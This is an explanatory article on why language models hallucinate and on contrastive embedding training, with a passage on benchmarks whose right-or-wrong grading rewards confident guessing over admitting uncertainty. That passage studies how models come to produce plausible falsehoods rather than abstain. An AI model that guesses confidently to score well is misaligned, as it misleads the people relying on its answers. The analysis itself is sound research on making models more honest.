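The error rate depends on how hard valid texts are to recognise. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has read enough text can recognise a misspelling in a sentence it has never seen. But knowing a million people's birthdays does not help it with the next person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and colleagues analyse this case by assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. If a corpus contains ten million birthday statements, and two million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once, the singleton rate is 20%.

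Alan Turing devised an estimator that uses this rate to predict how often something new will turn up. If a fifth of the statements so far concern people who appear only once, about a fifth of future statements will concern people who have not appeared at all. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well have memorised some of the birthdays mentioned once, which are used here to estimate how many are missing.

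The exact bound subtracts the calibration term δ, a term that shrinks as the corpus grows, and, for birthdays, about half a percentage point (2/364). Kalai and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly the singleton rate. The 20% figure is therefore close to the best a calibrated model can do, and a model with other weaknesses could do much worse.

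Countries' capitals appear many times in a real corpus, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound therefore does not imply errors on them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely support the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

### What the bound assumes

The theorem assumes a finite corpus without errors. The version about birthdays also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in training and that each fact has only one wording. These assumptions mostly favour the model, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the data contain errors or facts have several wordings.

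The calibration assumption is different, because a model can avoid errors by violating it. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never produces a falsehood. But if the answer in the training texts is always a date, this model puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in them, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero. Its next-token loss is infinite because it gives the real dates a probability of zero.

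Next-token training therefore pushes a model away from this solution, but later training can move it back towards abstaining when it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues write that after such training, a model should not hallucinate and should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense. The theorem describes base models, so it doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every language model.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the corpus is not enough to prevent falsehoods, because the theorem already allows for such examples. If writers decline to answer 30% of the time, a calibrated model can learn to decline about as often. But the model needs to decline the questions it cannot answer, and the texts don't show which ones those are, because what writers don't know is a poor guide to what it doesn't know.

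### Why the errors survive later training

Developers have several ways to reduce these errors after pretraining, including web search, RLHF and checking whether a model gives the same answer twice. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist partly because of how developers measure progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess's expected score is therefore the probability that it is right, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores slightly higher on average than "I don't know".

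Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini has lower accuracy than o4-mini, even though o4-mini gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told the models to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's original accuracy was therefore lower because it was willing to abstain, not because it lacked knowledge.

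The researchers also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. It scores replies to real user requests out of ten. Even on WildBench, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

Benchmark scores affect models indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. A change that reduces guessing can therefore appear to make a model worse. This effect is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules to measure it. Human raters who favour confident answers can also encourage guessing during RLHF.

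### Scoring that makes abstaining worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and taking off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Suppose the model is 60% sure. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs one point and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points and the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

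Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. The model can then guess when the penalty is low and decline to answer when it is high, so one benchmark can test both behaviors.

They tested this on SimpleQA in February 2026 with four frontier models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the results with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

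| Model | Accuracy, ordinary question | Wrong answers, ordinary question | Accuracy when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

The check greatly reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

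The gains in the last column come from giving the model a second attempt, not from abstaining. Errors carry no penalty in that condition, which makes abstaining pointless, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers. Because the experiment used models that were already trained, it shows which scoring rules would favour the check, but not how much less a model would hallucinate if its developers had used those rules throughout training.

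As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, an open rubric also differs from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model that abstains well when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer might still guess too readily when the question doesn't.

### Accuracy and abstention in current models

A newer benchmark measures knowledge and abstention separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It uses three measures:

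- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hallucination rate** is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. The others are partial answers and refusals.
- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and refusals neither add nor subtract points.

The first results, in November 2025, were poor. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, according to the paper's abstract on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. Only three models scored above zero, so the rest gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its lead came mainly from greater knowledge, since its accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, previously the most accurate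 model.

Scores rose quickly over the following year, and by early September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models answer its 3,000 questions without tools such as web search. Three models stand out in the results. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

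| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most about 48% | 4% | at most 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but answers far fewer questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, though it leads in neither accuracy nor hallucination rate. Knowing more facts and declining to answer when a fact is missing are therefore separate abilities, at least in the behavior of current models.

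In earlier results, too, the most accurate model was not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that GPT-5.5 had more knowledge than its peers but abstained less often when it lacked the answer. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a small model far from the top for accuracy, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can get a low rate by refusing most questions.

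The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the 40 questions it didn't get right, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, even though it gives no more wrong answers. The net score avoids this problem but sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is too low for a question about a medical dose and perhaps too high for a pub quiz.

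Some prominent rankings now take abstention into account. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's main index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, since it changes a score that developers already compete on. But other parts of the index, including its 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, still grade answers only as right or wrong.

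### Other causes and other training signals

Fluent falsehoods also occur where the facts are not rare. A published book or article usually appears in many places, such as library catalogues, other papers and its author's website, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their bound sets only a minimum error rate, so it allows for these extra errors but does not predict them.

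Miscounting letters is another error of this type. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but the model receives the text as tokens rather than individual letters.

A rival account puts more weight on frequency. On rare ciphers, GPT-4 sometimes produced a likely sentence instead of the correct one, and the same could happen with facts. A model that has read the right answer several times may still produce a more familiar name or date that fits the sentence. This account predicts errors that lean towards common answers, while the birthday model predicts errors spread evenly over the possible dates. Both effects can occur together, and a low singleton rate would not prevent errors caused by frequency.

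Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) and Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), both cited in the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, reach a similar conclusion through a different theoretical approach. They study a trade-off between avoiding invalid outputs and producing the full range of valid ones. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or miss part of what is valid. Abstaining is one way to take the second option, because the model gives up some correct answers to avoid wrong ones.

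Changing the training signal could address the problem earlier. The next-token loss does not distinguish true alternatives from false ones, so penalising falsehoods in particular requires a way to recognise them. Kalai and colleagues describe a method by Hanneke and colleagues (2018) in which a judge, such as a person, checks whether the learner's outputs are valid. The method needs a reasonable amount of data but an impractical amount of computation.

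The preprint also cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning a model on new information can lower its hallucination rate at first and then raise it. This may be because such training rewards the model for stating things it did not previously know, which is also what it does when it guesses.

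## Contrastive training: telling matching pairs from mismatched ones

Contrastive training sets a narrower task than next-token prediction. The model receives a query and a set of candidate texts, one of which matches the query, and the loss depends only on how highly it scores the matching text relative to the others. The matching text is always among the candidates, so the model never has to produce it.

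### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of matching pairs, such as questions and their answers. A neural network called an encoder turns each question and each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The software scales each embedding to a length of 1, so they all lie on a sphere in a space with hundreds of dimensions. It then computes the similarity of every question to every answer, usually as a dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. For embeddings of length 1, similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

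A batch of *n* pairs gives *n* × *n* similarities. Only *n* of them belong to matching pairs, and training treats all the others as mismatches, so nobody has to label any. The usual loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018. Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025), in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*, use this form of it:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{s(q_i,d_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q_i,d_j)/\tau}}$$

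Here $s(q_i,d_j)$ is the similarity of query *i* to text *j*, and τ is the temperature, a small positive number that controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text. InfoNCE is therefore a cross-entropy, like the next-token loss, but the candidates are the texts in the batch instead of the tokens in the vocabulary. With only two candidates, it has the same form as the loss for most reward models in RLHF.

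Suppose a query has a similarity of 0.9 to its match and 0.7 and 0.1 to two mismatches, and the temperature is 0.1:

| Candidate | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ | Probability | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.9 | 8,103 | 88.05% | −1.195 |
| Close mismatch | 0.7 | 1,097 | 11.92% | 1.192 |
| Distant mismatch | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.003 |

The loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. Its slope with respect to an item's similarity to the query is the item's probability divided by the temperature for a mismatch, and the probability minus 1, divided by the temperature, for the match. Training moves against the slope, so it pulls the match closer to the query and pushes the mismatches away. The mismatch with similarity 0.7 receives 99.8% of the push.

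The temperature determines how unevenly the push is divided among the mismatches. At a temperature of 1, the three probabilities would be 44%, 36% and 20%, and the close mismatch would receive only 65% of the push.

### Hard negatives

Researchers call a mismatch that is close to the query a hard negative. If another unrelated text at 0.1 replaced the item at 0.7, the match would already have a probability of 99.93%. Both the pull and the total push would be about 180 times weaker, so the model would learn almost nothing from that query. Most randomly chosen texts are unrelated to the query, so developers use very large batches, which are more likely to contain a hard negative, or search for hard negatives.

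Nussbaum and Duderstadt used both large batches and hard negatives to train the embedding model Nomic Embed v2. The first stage used batches of 16,384 pairs, or about 268 million similarities per step. Each batch came from a single dataset, so the model could not rule out a mismatch just because it came from a different source. The temperature was 0.02. At that temperature, if the matching pair had a similarity of 0.9, a lone mismatch at 0.7 would have a probability of only 0.005%, and it would need a similarity of 0.88 to get 27%. In the second stage, each batch had 256 queries, each with 10 hard negatives that an existing search model had found.

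The supposed mismatch most similar to a query is sometimes a correct answer that nobody labelled. Suppose the training data match "What is the capital of Australia?" with one encyclopedia page, and a second page also gives Canberra. Using the second page as a hard negative would teach the model to push a correct answer away from the query. A common remedy is to discard any candidate whose similarity to the query is above 95% of the match's. If the match has a similarity of 0.9, the cutoff is 0.855. Because the rule depends only on similarity, it could also discard a page that wrongly gives Sydney, which would be a very useful mismatch.

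Supposed matches can be wrong too, for example when a web page's title has little to do with its text. For most of their data, Nussbaum and Duderstadt therefore kept a pair only if an older embedding model ranked the text among the two most similar to its query in a segment of a million examples. The final dataset had 1.6 billion pairs. Such filtering removes bad pairs, but probably also good ones that the older model ranked too low.

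### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss rewards when the number of mismatches is very large. Apart from a constant, it approaches the sum of two terms:

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

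Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $y$ are a matching pair, and $x^-$ is a random item. The first term is lowest when the two members of every pair have the same embedding, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, which they call uniformity.

Neither alignment nor uniformity is enough alone. An encoder that gives every text the same embedding is perfectly aligned but useless. In the example with three candidates, it would give each candidate a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. An encoder that scatters texts at random would be uniform, but matching texts would be no closer together than mismatched ones.

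To see both properties, Wang and Isola trained small networks to place photographs of ten kinds of object on a circle. Contrastive training spread the photographs more evenly than training on class labels did, while keeping two altered copies of the same photograph close together. They also trained encoders on simple measures of alignment and uniformity instead of the contrastive loss, and these did as well or better on later tasks. This is good evidence that most of the benefit of contrastive training comes from these two properties.

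The geometry also makes the embeddings easy to reuse. A tight cluster on a sphere forms a cap, and a single flat cut separates a cap from the rest of the sphere. So a linear classifier can recognise any class whose members lie close together. In ordinary flat space, other points can surround a cluster, and no single cut would isolate it. But neither term of the loss uses class labels, so whether dogs or legal contracts form a cluster depends on which items are paired in the training data and on how the encoder generalises.

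### Search, clustering and classification

In search, the software embeds every document once and stores the embeddings in an index. To answer a new query, it only has to run the encoder once and compare the result with the stored embeddings. Clustering needs no query and puts texts whose embeddings are close into the same group.

*On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes similarity from relevance. Similarity is symmetric, as between two paraphrases, while relevance has a direction, from a question to a text that answers it. The contrastive loss treats both as matching pairs, so which of the two the model learns depends on the pairs chosen for training.

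Zero-shot classification is classification without labelled examples. To classify a photograph, the software embeds it along with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. This requires a model that embeds images and text in the same space. The best-known early example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*.

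CLIP's developers first tried captioning, in which a model predicts the words that accompany an image. The text beside a photograph of a dog might give its breed, name or location, and a captioning model has to use much of its capacity to model this variation. In the developers' tests, the captioning model learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred, in any order. Replacing word prediction with a contrastive loss made learning another four times faster.

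The final models trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. The best one reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its labelled training images, about the same as a well-known network that trained on all 1.28 million of them. The loss was chosen for efficiency, given the computing budgets and aims of 2021, so the choice does not show that captioning teaches a model less in the long run.

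Benchmarks for text embeddings cover many uses. According to Zhang and colleagues, the English version of the main one, MTEB, has 56 datasets, and its multilingual extension has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. BEIR, the part of MTEB for English search, scores a model out of 100 by how high the relevant documents rank in its first ten results. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) list BEIR scores for six models, from 55.2 for Snowflake Arctic to 62.8 for Qwen3 Embedding. They also note that researchers have often accused embedding models of overfitting to BEIR.

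Scores are much lower on BRIGHT, where the relevant document helps answer a complex question but often shares few words with it. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (October 2026), Wikum, Mishra and colleagues further trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on part of each BRIGHT dataset. It retrieved 98.2% of the relevant documents for its training queries but only 24.5% for new ones. Each dataset had 53 to 135 training queries, so some overfitting was to be expected.

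### Why an embedding model cannot write

The ideal solution to InfoNCE shows what the similarity scores mean. Suppose text *d* goes with query *q* with probability $p(d\mid q)$, and the mismatches come at random from a corpus in which *d* has a frequency of $p(d)$. If a particular candidate is the match, it came from the first distribution and all the others came from the second. By Bayes' rule, its chance of being the match is therefore proportional to $p(d\mid q)/p(d)$. The cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these chances, which requires

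$$\frac{s(q,d)}{\tau}=\log\frac{p(d\mid q)}{p(d)}+c(q)$$

The term $c(q)$ is the same for every candidate, so it cancels out in the loss. An ideal score therefore estimates how much more likely a text is given the query than in general.

In the Australian example, suppose that "Sydney" is four times as common an answer as "Canberra" across the whole corpus:

| Answer | Share for this question | Share in the whole corpus | Ratio |
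|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Sydney | 40% | 0.4% | 100 |

An ideal next-token model favours Canberra by three to two, while an ideal contrastive model favours it by six to one. If the corpus shares were swapped, the ratios would be 150 for Canberra and 400 for Sydney, so the contrastive model would rank Sydney first. The contrastive score rewards answers that are distinctive to the question, so it can rank a false answer first even when the true one is the more common reply.

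Such a score can rank candidates, but it is not a probability distribution over texts. To turn it into one, you would have to multiply each ratio by the text's frequency in the corpus, which the model doesn't estimate. Hard negatives complicate this conversion further, because the ratio's denominator then becomes how often a text appears as a negative for that query.

Even with the correct distribution, an embedding model would have no practical way to write, because it scores complete texts and something else has to supply them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, far too many to score one by one. A next-token model avoids this problem by choosing one token at a time.

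### Recovering text from an embedding

This limitation concerns the model's output, not the information in its embeddings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a separate language model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. A single attempt gave poor results, but repeatedly embedding the guess, comparing the result with the target embedding and revising the guess recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word.

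The decoder was a separately trained generative model, so the embedding model itself still could not generate text. But the result shows that a contrastive embedding can preserve the exact wording of a short text. A leaked database of embeddings can therefore expose private text. Morris and colleagues recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Later models use one network trained both to embed and to generate text.

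### Details that the batch never tests

A detail can be present in an embedding and still have little effect on similarity. Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a horse eating grass, and the captions are "the horse is eating the grass", "a red bus in the rain" and "two children on a beach". A model can pick the right caption just by recognising the horse. It would need to use word order to reject "the grass is eating the horse", but even a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size used for CLIP, is very unlikely to contain that caption. Once the model assigns nearly all the probability to the matching caption, the slope of the loss is close to zero, so training on that batch does little to teach it what is eating what.

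Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words, and What to Do About It?* A bag of words records which words a text contains but not their order. The researchers asked models to choose between a correct caption and one with its parts swapped, so guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored about 60% on relations such as "eating". Shuffling the words of captions also barely lowered scores on standard image search benchmarks, so models could do well on them with little knowledge of word order.

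The researchers then trained CLIP further with swapped captions as hard negatives, and its accuracy on relations rose to about 80%. The same kind of loss can therefore teach word order when the mismatched captions differ in word order. But some of the gain may come from a shortcut, because a model can learn to reject odd sentences like "The grass is eating the horse" without using the picture.

The same reasoning applies to any other feature, such as a number, a date or the word "not". If the other items in the batch differ from the match in ways that are easier to detect, a model can reach a low loss without giving that feature any weight. Next-token prediction, by contrast, trains the model to predict every word of the text.

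### The number of answers that fit in a vector

Weller and colleagues describe a limit that better mismatches would not remove. An embedding with *d* entries has *d* dimensions, and the similarity scores for a query all depend on where one point lies in that space. They consider a collection of *n* documents and require that, for every possible set of *k* documents, some query ranks exactly that set at the top. Every document in the set must also score at least 2γ above every document outside it. The number of dimensions then has to satisfy

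$$\binom{n}{k}\le\Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. Given any two of these sets, each contains at least one document that the other lacks, so the required gap in scores means the embeddings of their queries must be at least 2γ apart. The right side is an upper bound on how many points on a sphere can all be at least that far apart.

With 100 documents there are 4,950 possible pairs. If γ is 0.1, 11 raised to the number of dimensions must be at least 4,950. Since 11³ is 1,331 and 11⁴ is 14,641, at least four dimensions are necessary. For a million documents and the same γ, the minimum is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web search systems mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have around 4,096.

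To see what training can achieve in the best case, Weller and colleagues removed the encoder and adjusted the embeddings of queries and documents directly. They did this with InfoNCE, on the test data itself, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 18 dimensions, this worked for up to about 99 documents, although under the bound four dimensions could be enough. With 45 dimensions, it worked for about 626. They fitted a curve to these results, which stop at 45 dimensions, and extrapolated far beyond them, to 1.7 million documents at 768 dimensions and 250 million at 4,096.

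Their natural-language test, LIMIT, is very simple. It has 50,000 short descriptions of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?". Exactly two people are right for each query. The right answers all come from a group of 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair of them. A small version contains only those 46 descriptions. Recall is the share of right answers that appear among the top results:

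| Model | BEIR score | LIMIT: recall in top 100 | Small LIMIT: recall in top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 62.8 | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Embedding | 62.7 | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM 7B | 57.4 | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 57.1 | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Promptriever 8B | 56.4 | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 55.2 | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several embeddings per text) | – | 54.8% | 83.5% |
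| BM25 (keyword search) | – | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Qwen3 Embedding has the highest BEIR score of the six single-embedding models but the second-lowest recall on LIMIT. Keyword search does best because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, keyword search's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 descriptions and 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly.

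### Whether dimension is to blame

The dimension limit does not explain the low LIMIT scores well. In Weller and colleagues' experiment, directly adjusted embeddings solved the small version with 12 dimensions, while models with thousands of dimensions failed. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, point out that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any *k* documents, so five are enough for LIMIT. That solution is fragile because the gaps between scores can be extremely small. The revised version of Weller and colleagues' paper accepts the 2*k* + 1 result but adds that the construction generally requires infinite precision.

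In *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues calculated the largest gap that any arrangement allows. For sets of *k* documents in a large collection, it is about 1/√*k*, or 0.1 for sets of 100. Weller and colleagues assumed a gap twice that size, so their figures for sets of 100 and 1,000 describe a requirement that no number of dimensions could meet.

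Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues then proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) that a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is enough to get close to the largest possible gap. That number grows slowly with the size of the collection, which helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions can be used to search billions of items. For sets of 100 from a million documents, the formula gives about 920 times an unspecified constant, so the number of dimensions could still limit a system that had to return any large set on demand.

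The loss function also affects how many dimensions training needs. Bangachev and colleagues compared InfoNCE with a sigmoid loss, which classifies each pair as a match or a mismatch independently of the other candidates. After 100,000 training steps, the sigmoid loss had separated matches from mismatches with far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE. Some of the limit that Weller and colleagues measured with directly adjusted embeddings therefore comes from InfoNCE. However, these experiments involve no language, and Weller and colleagues report that developers of text embeddings almost never use sigmoid losses because these losses perform worse in practice.

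Wikum and colleagues investigated what limits retrieval in trained models. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, calculated a query embedding that ranked the right documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, even with the small encoder DistilBERT. Trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often fell below 25%. The 95% figure is an optimistic upper bound, because the calculation uses the right answers, but it shows that much better results are possible with the same document embeddings. The difficulty is learning to map new queries to suitable embeddings.

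They also constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly, but that no method relying on averages over the training data could learn in a reasonable time. Gradient training is such a method under certain conditions. Because the task is contrived, it proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show that ordinary search is one of them.

On LIMIT itself, the trained Qwen3 model retrieved 6.8% of the right documents for new queries, despite a perfect score on its training queries. GTE-ModernColBERT, trained with the same kind of contrastive loss, retrieved 99.8%. It keeps a separate embedding for every token, finds the closest document token for each query token, and adds up those similarities, so "apples" in a query can match "apples" in a document directly. Most of Qwen3's failure on this test must come from compressing each text into a single embedding, and from how such an encoder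 generalises, rather than from the contrastive objective.

*No More K-means* (2026) also reports that models with one embedding per text found fewer than 5% of the right documents in their top five results on LIMIT, compared with 78.6% for a method with several. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, prove that for some collections a single embedding would have to be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, while a set of embeddings of moderate total size is enough. Using several embeddings takes more storage, since a 100-token document needs about 100 embeddings instead of one.

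## Training one model both to embed and to generate

Unlike an embedding model, a next-token model can write, but its internal states make poor embeddings until someone retrains it. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The simplest ways to get an embedding are to average the final layer's hidden states or to use only the last token's state from that layer.

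*GRACE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averaged the final states of four chat models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The resulting embeddings scored between 30.3 and 45.5 on the MTEB benchmark. Ordinary contrastive training raised the scores by 8 to 13 points.

### Why a next-token model embeds badly

One proposed cause is causal attention, which lets each token use only the tokens before it. In "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", the state for "Sydney" cannot reflect the word "not". An average of the states therefore includes many that reflect only part of the sentence. Next-token training needs this restriction because the model could otherwise read the token it is supposed to predict.

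The other proposed cause is that retrieval and next-token prediction train the model's states for different uses. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ULME* that retrieval needs one state for the whole text, which software can compare with the states of other texts, whereas next-token prediction needs a state at every position that singles out the next word. The state at the last token of a question can draw on the whole question, but it also has to predict the first word of the answer.

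LLM2Vec, which BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both causes in three steps, summarised by An, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Text2Token*:

1. It removes the restriction on attention, so every token can use the whole text.
2. It briefly trains the model to fill in hidden words, which teaches it to use the words on both sides.
3. It applies contrastive training without labels. The model reads each text twice with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the two embeddings count as a matching pair.

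Access to the whole text doesn't seem to be enough by itself to produce good embeddings. A method called Echo keeps causal attention but gives the model the text twice, so tokens in the second copy can use all of the first. In results that Liu and colleagues reproduce for Qwen3-8B, Echo scored 41.8 on MTEB and LLM2Vec scored 56.8.

However, a good embedding still has something in common with the states a model uses to predict tokens. An and colleagues took embeddings from contrastively trained language models and passed them through the original output layer, which contrastive training had not used. This layer turns a state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. For a sentence about the noori, a 14-stringed instrument that sounds like a djembe, the highest-scoring tokens included "instrument", "string" and, for one model, "drum", a word that wasn't in the sentence.

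They then reversed the process and trained a model to predict a text's key words from its embedding, with no contrastive loss. They report results competitive with the unsupervised version of LLM2Vec. Predicting tokens can therefore produce useful embeddings if the target describes the whole text rather than just the next word.

### Masked words and next tokens

Comparisons between existing models rarely isolate the effect of the objective, because the largest next-token models have far more parameters and training data than the largest masked-word models. Two studies from 2025 controlled for these differences.

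In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained the Ettin models, which are pairs of models with 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Both models in a pair were trained with the same recipe on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens. One learned to predict masked words from the text on both sides, and the other learned to predict the next token. The masked-word models were better at classification and retrieval, and the next-token models at generation. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, a masked-word model with 400 million parameters beat a next-token model with 1 billion.

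The researchers also continued training each kind of model on the other objective, but the converted models remained worse than those trained on the suitable objective from the start. Because the attention pattern changed along with the objective, the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues viewed switching objectives more favourably in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters and tested them on tasks that depend on good representations of text. Masked-word training generally gave better results, but models trained to predict the next token learned more from limited data and were more stable during later fine-tuning. For a fixed amount of computation, next-token training followed by masked-word training worked best.

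The two findings are compatible. The Ettin experiment added a conversion stage to a finished model and compared it with a specialist, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues divided one training budget between the two objectives. Next-token training can be a good start for an embedding model even if a short conversion at the end doesn't fully replace the missing masked-word training. Neither result shows how to keep the model's ability to generate text, since a model that finishes with masked-word training is no longer being trained to generate.

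### Text models that keep both abilities

Contrastive training alone can destroy the ability to write. Sun and colleagues tested their models on six general tasks, including mathematics, factual questions and programming. For Qwen3-4B, the largest of the four, the averages were:

| Training | Embedding score (MTEB) | Average on general tasks |
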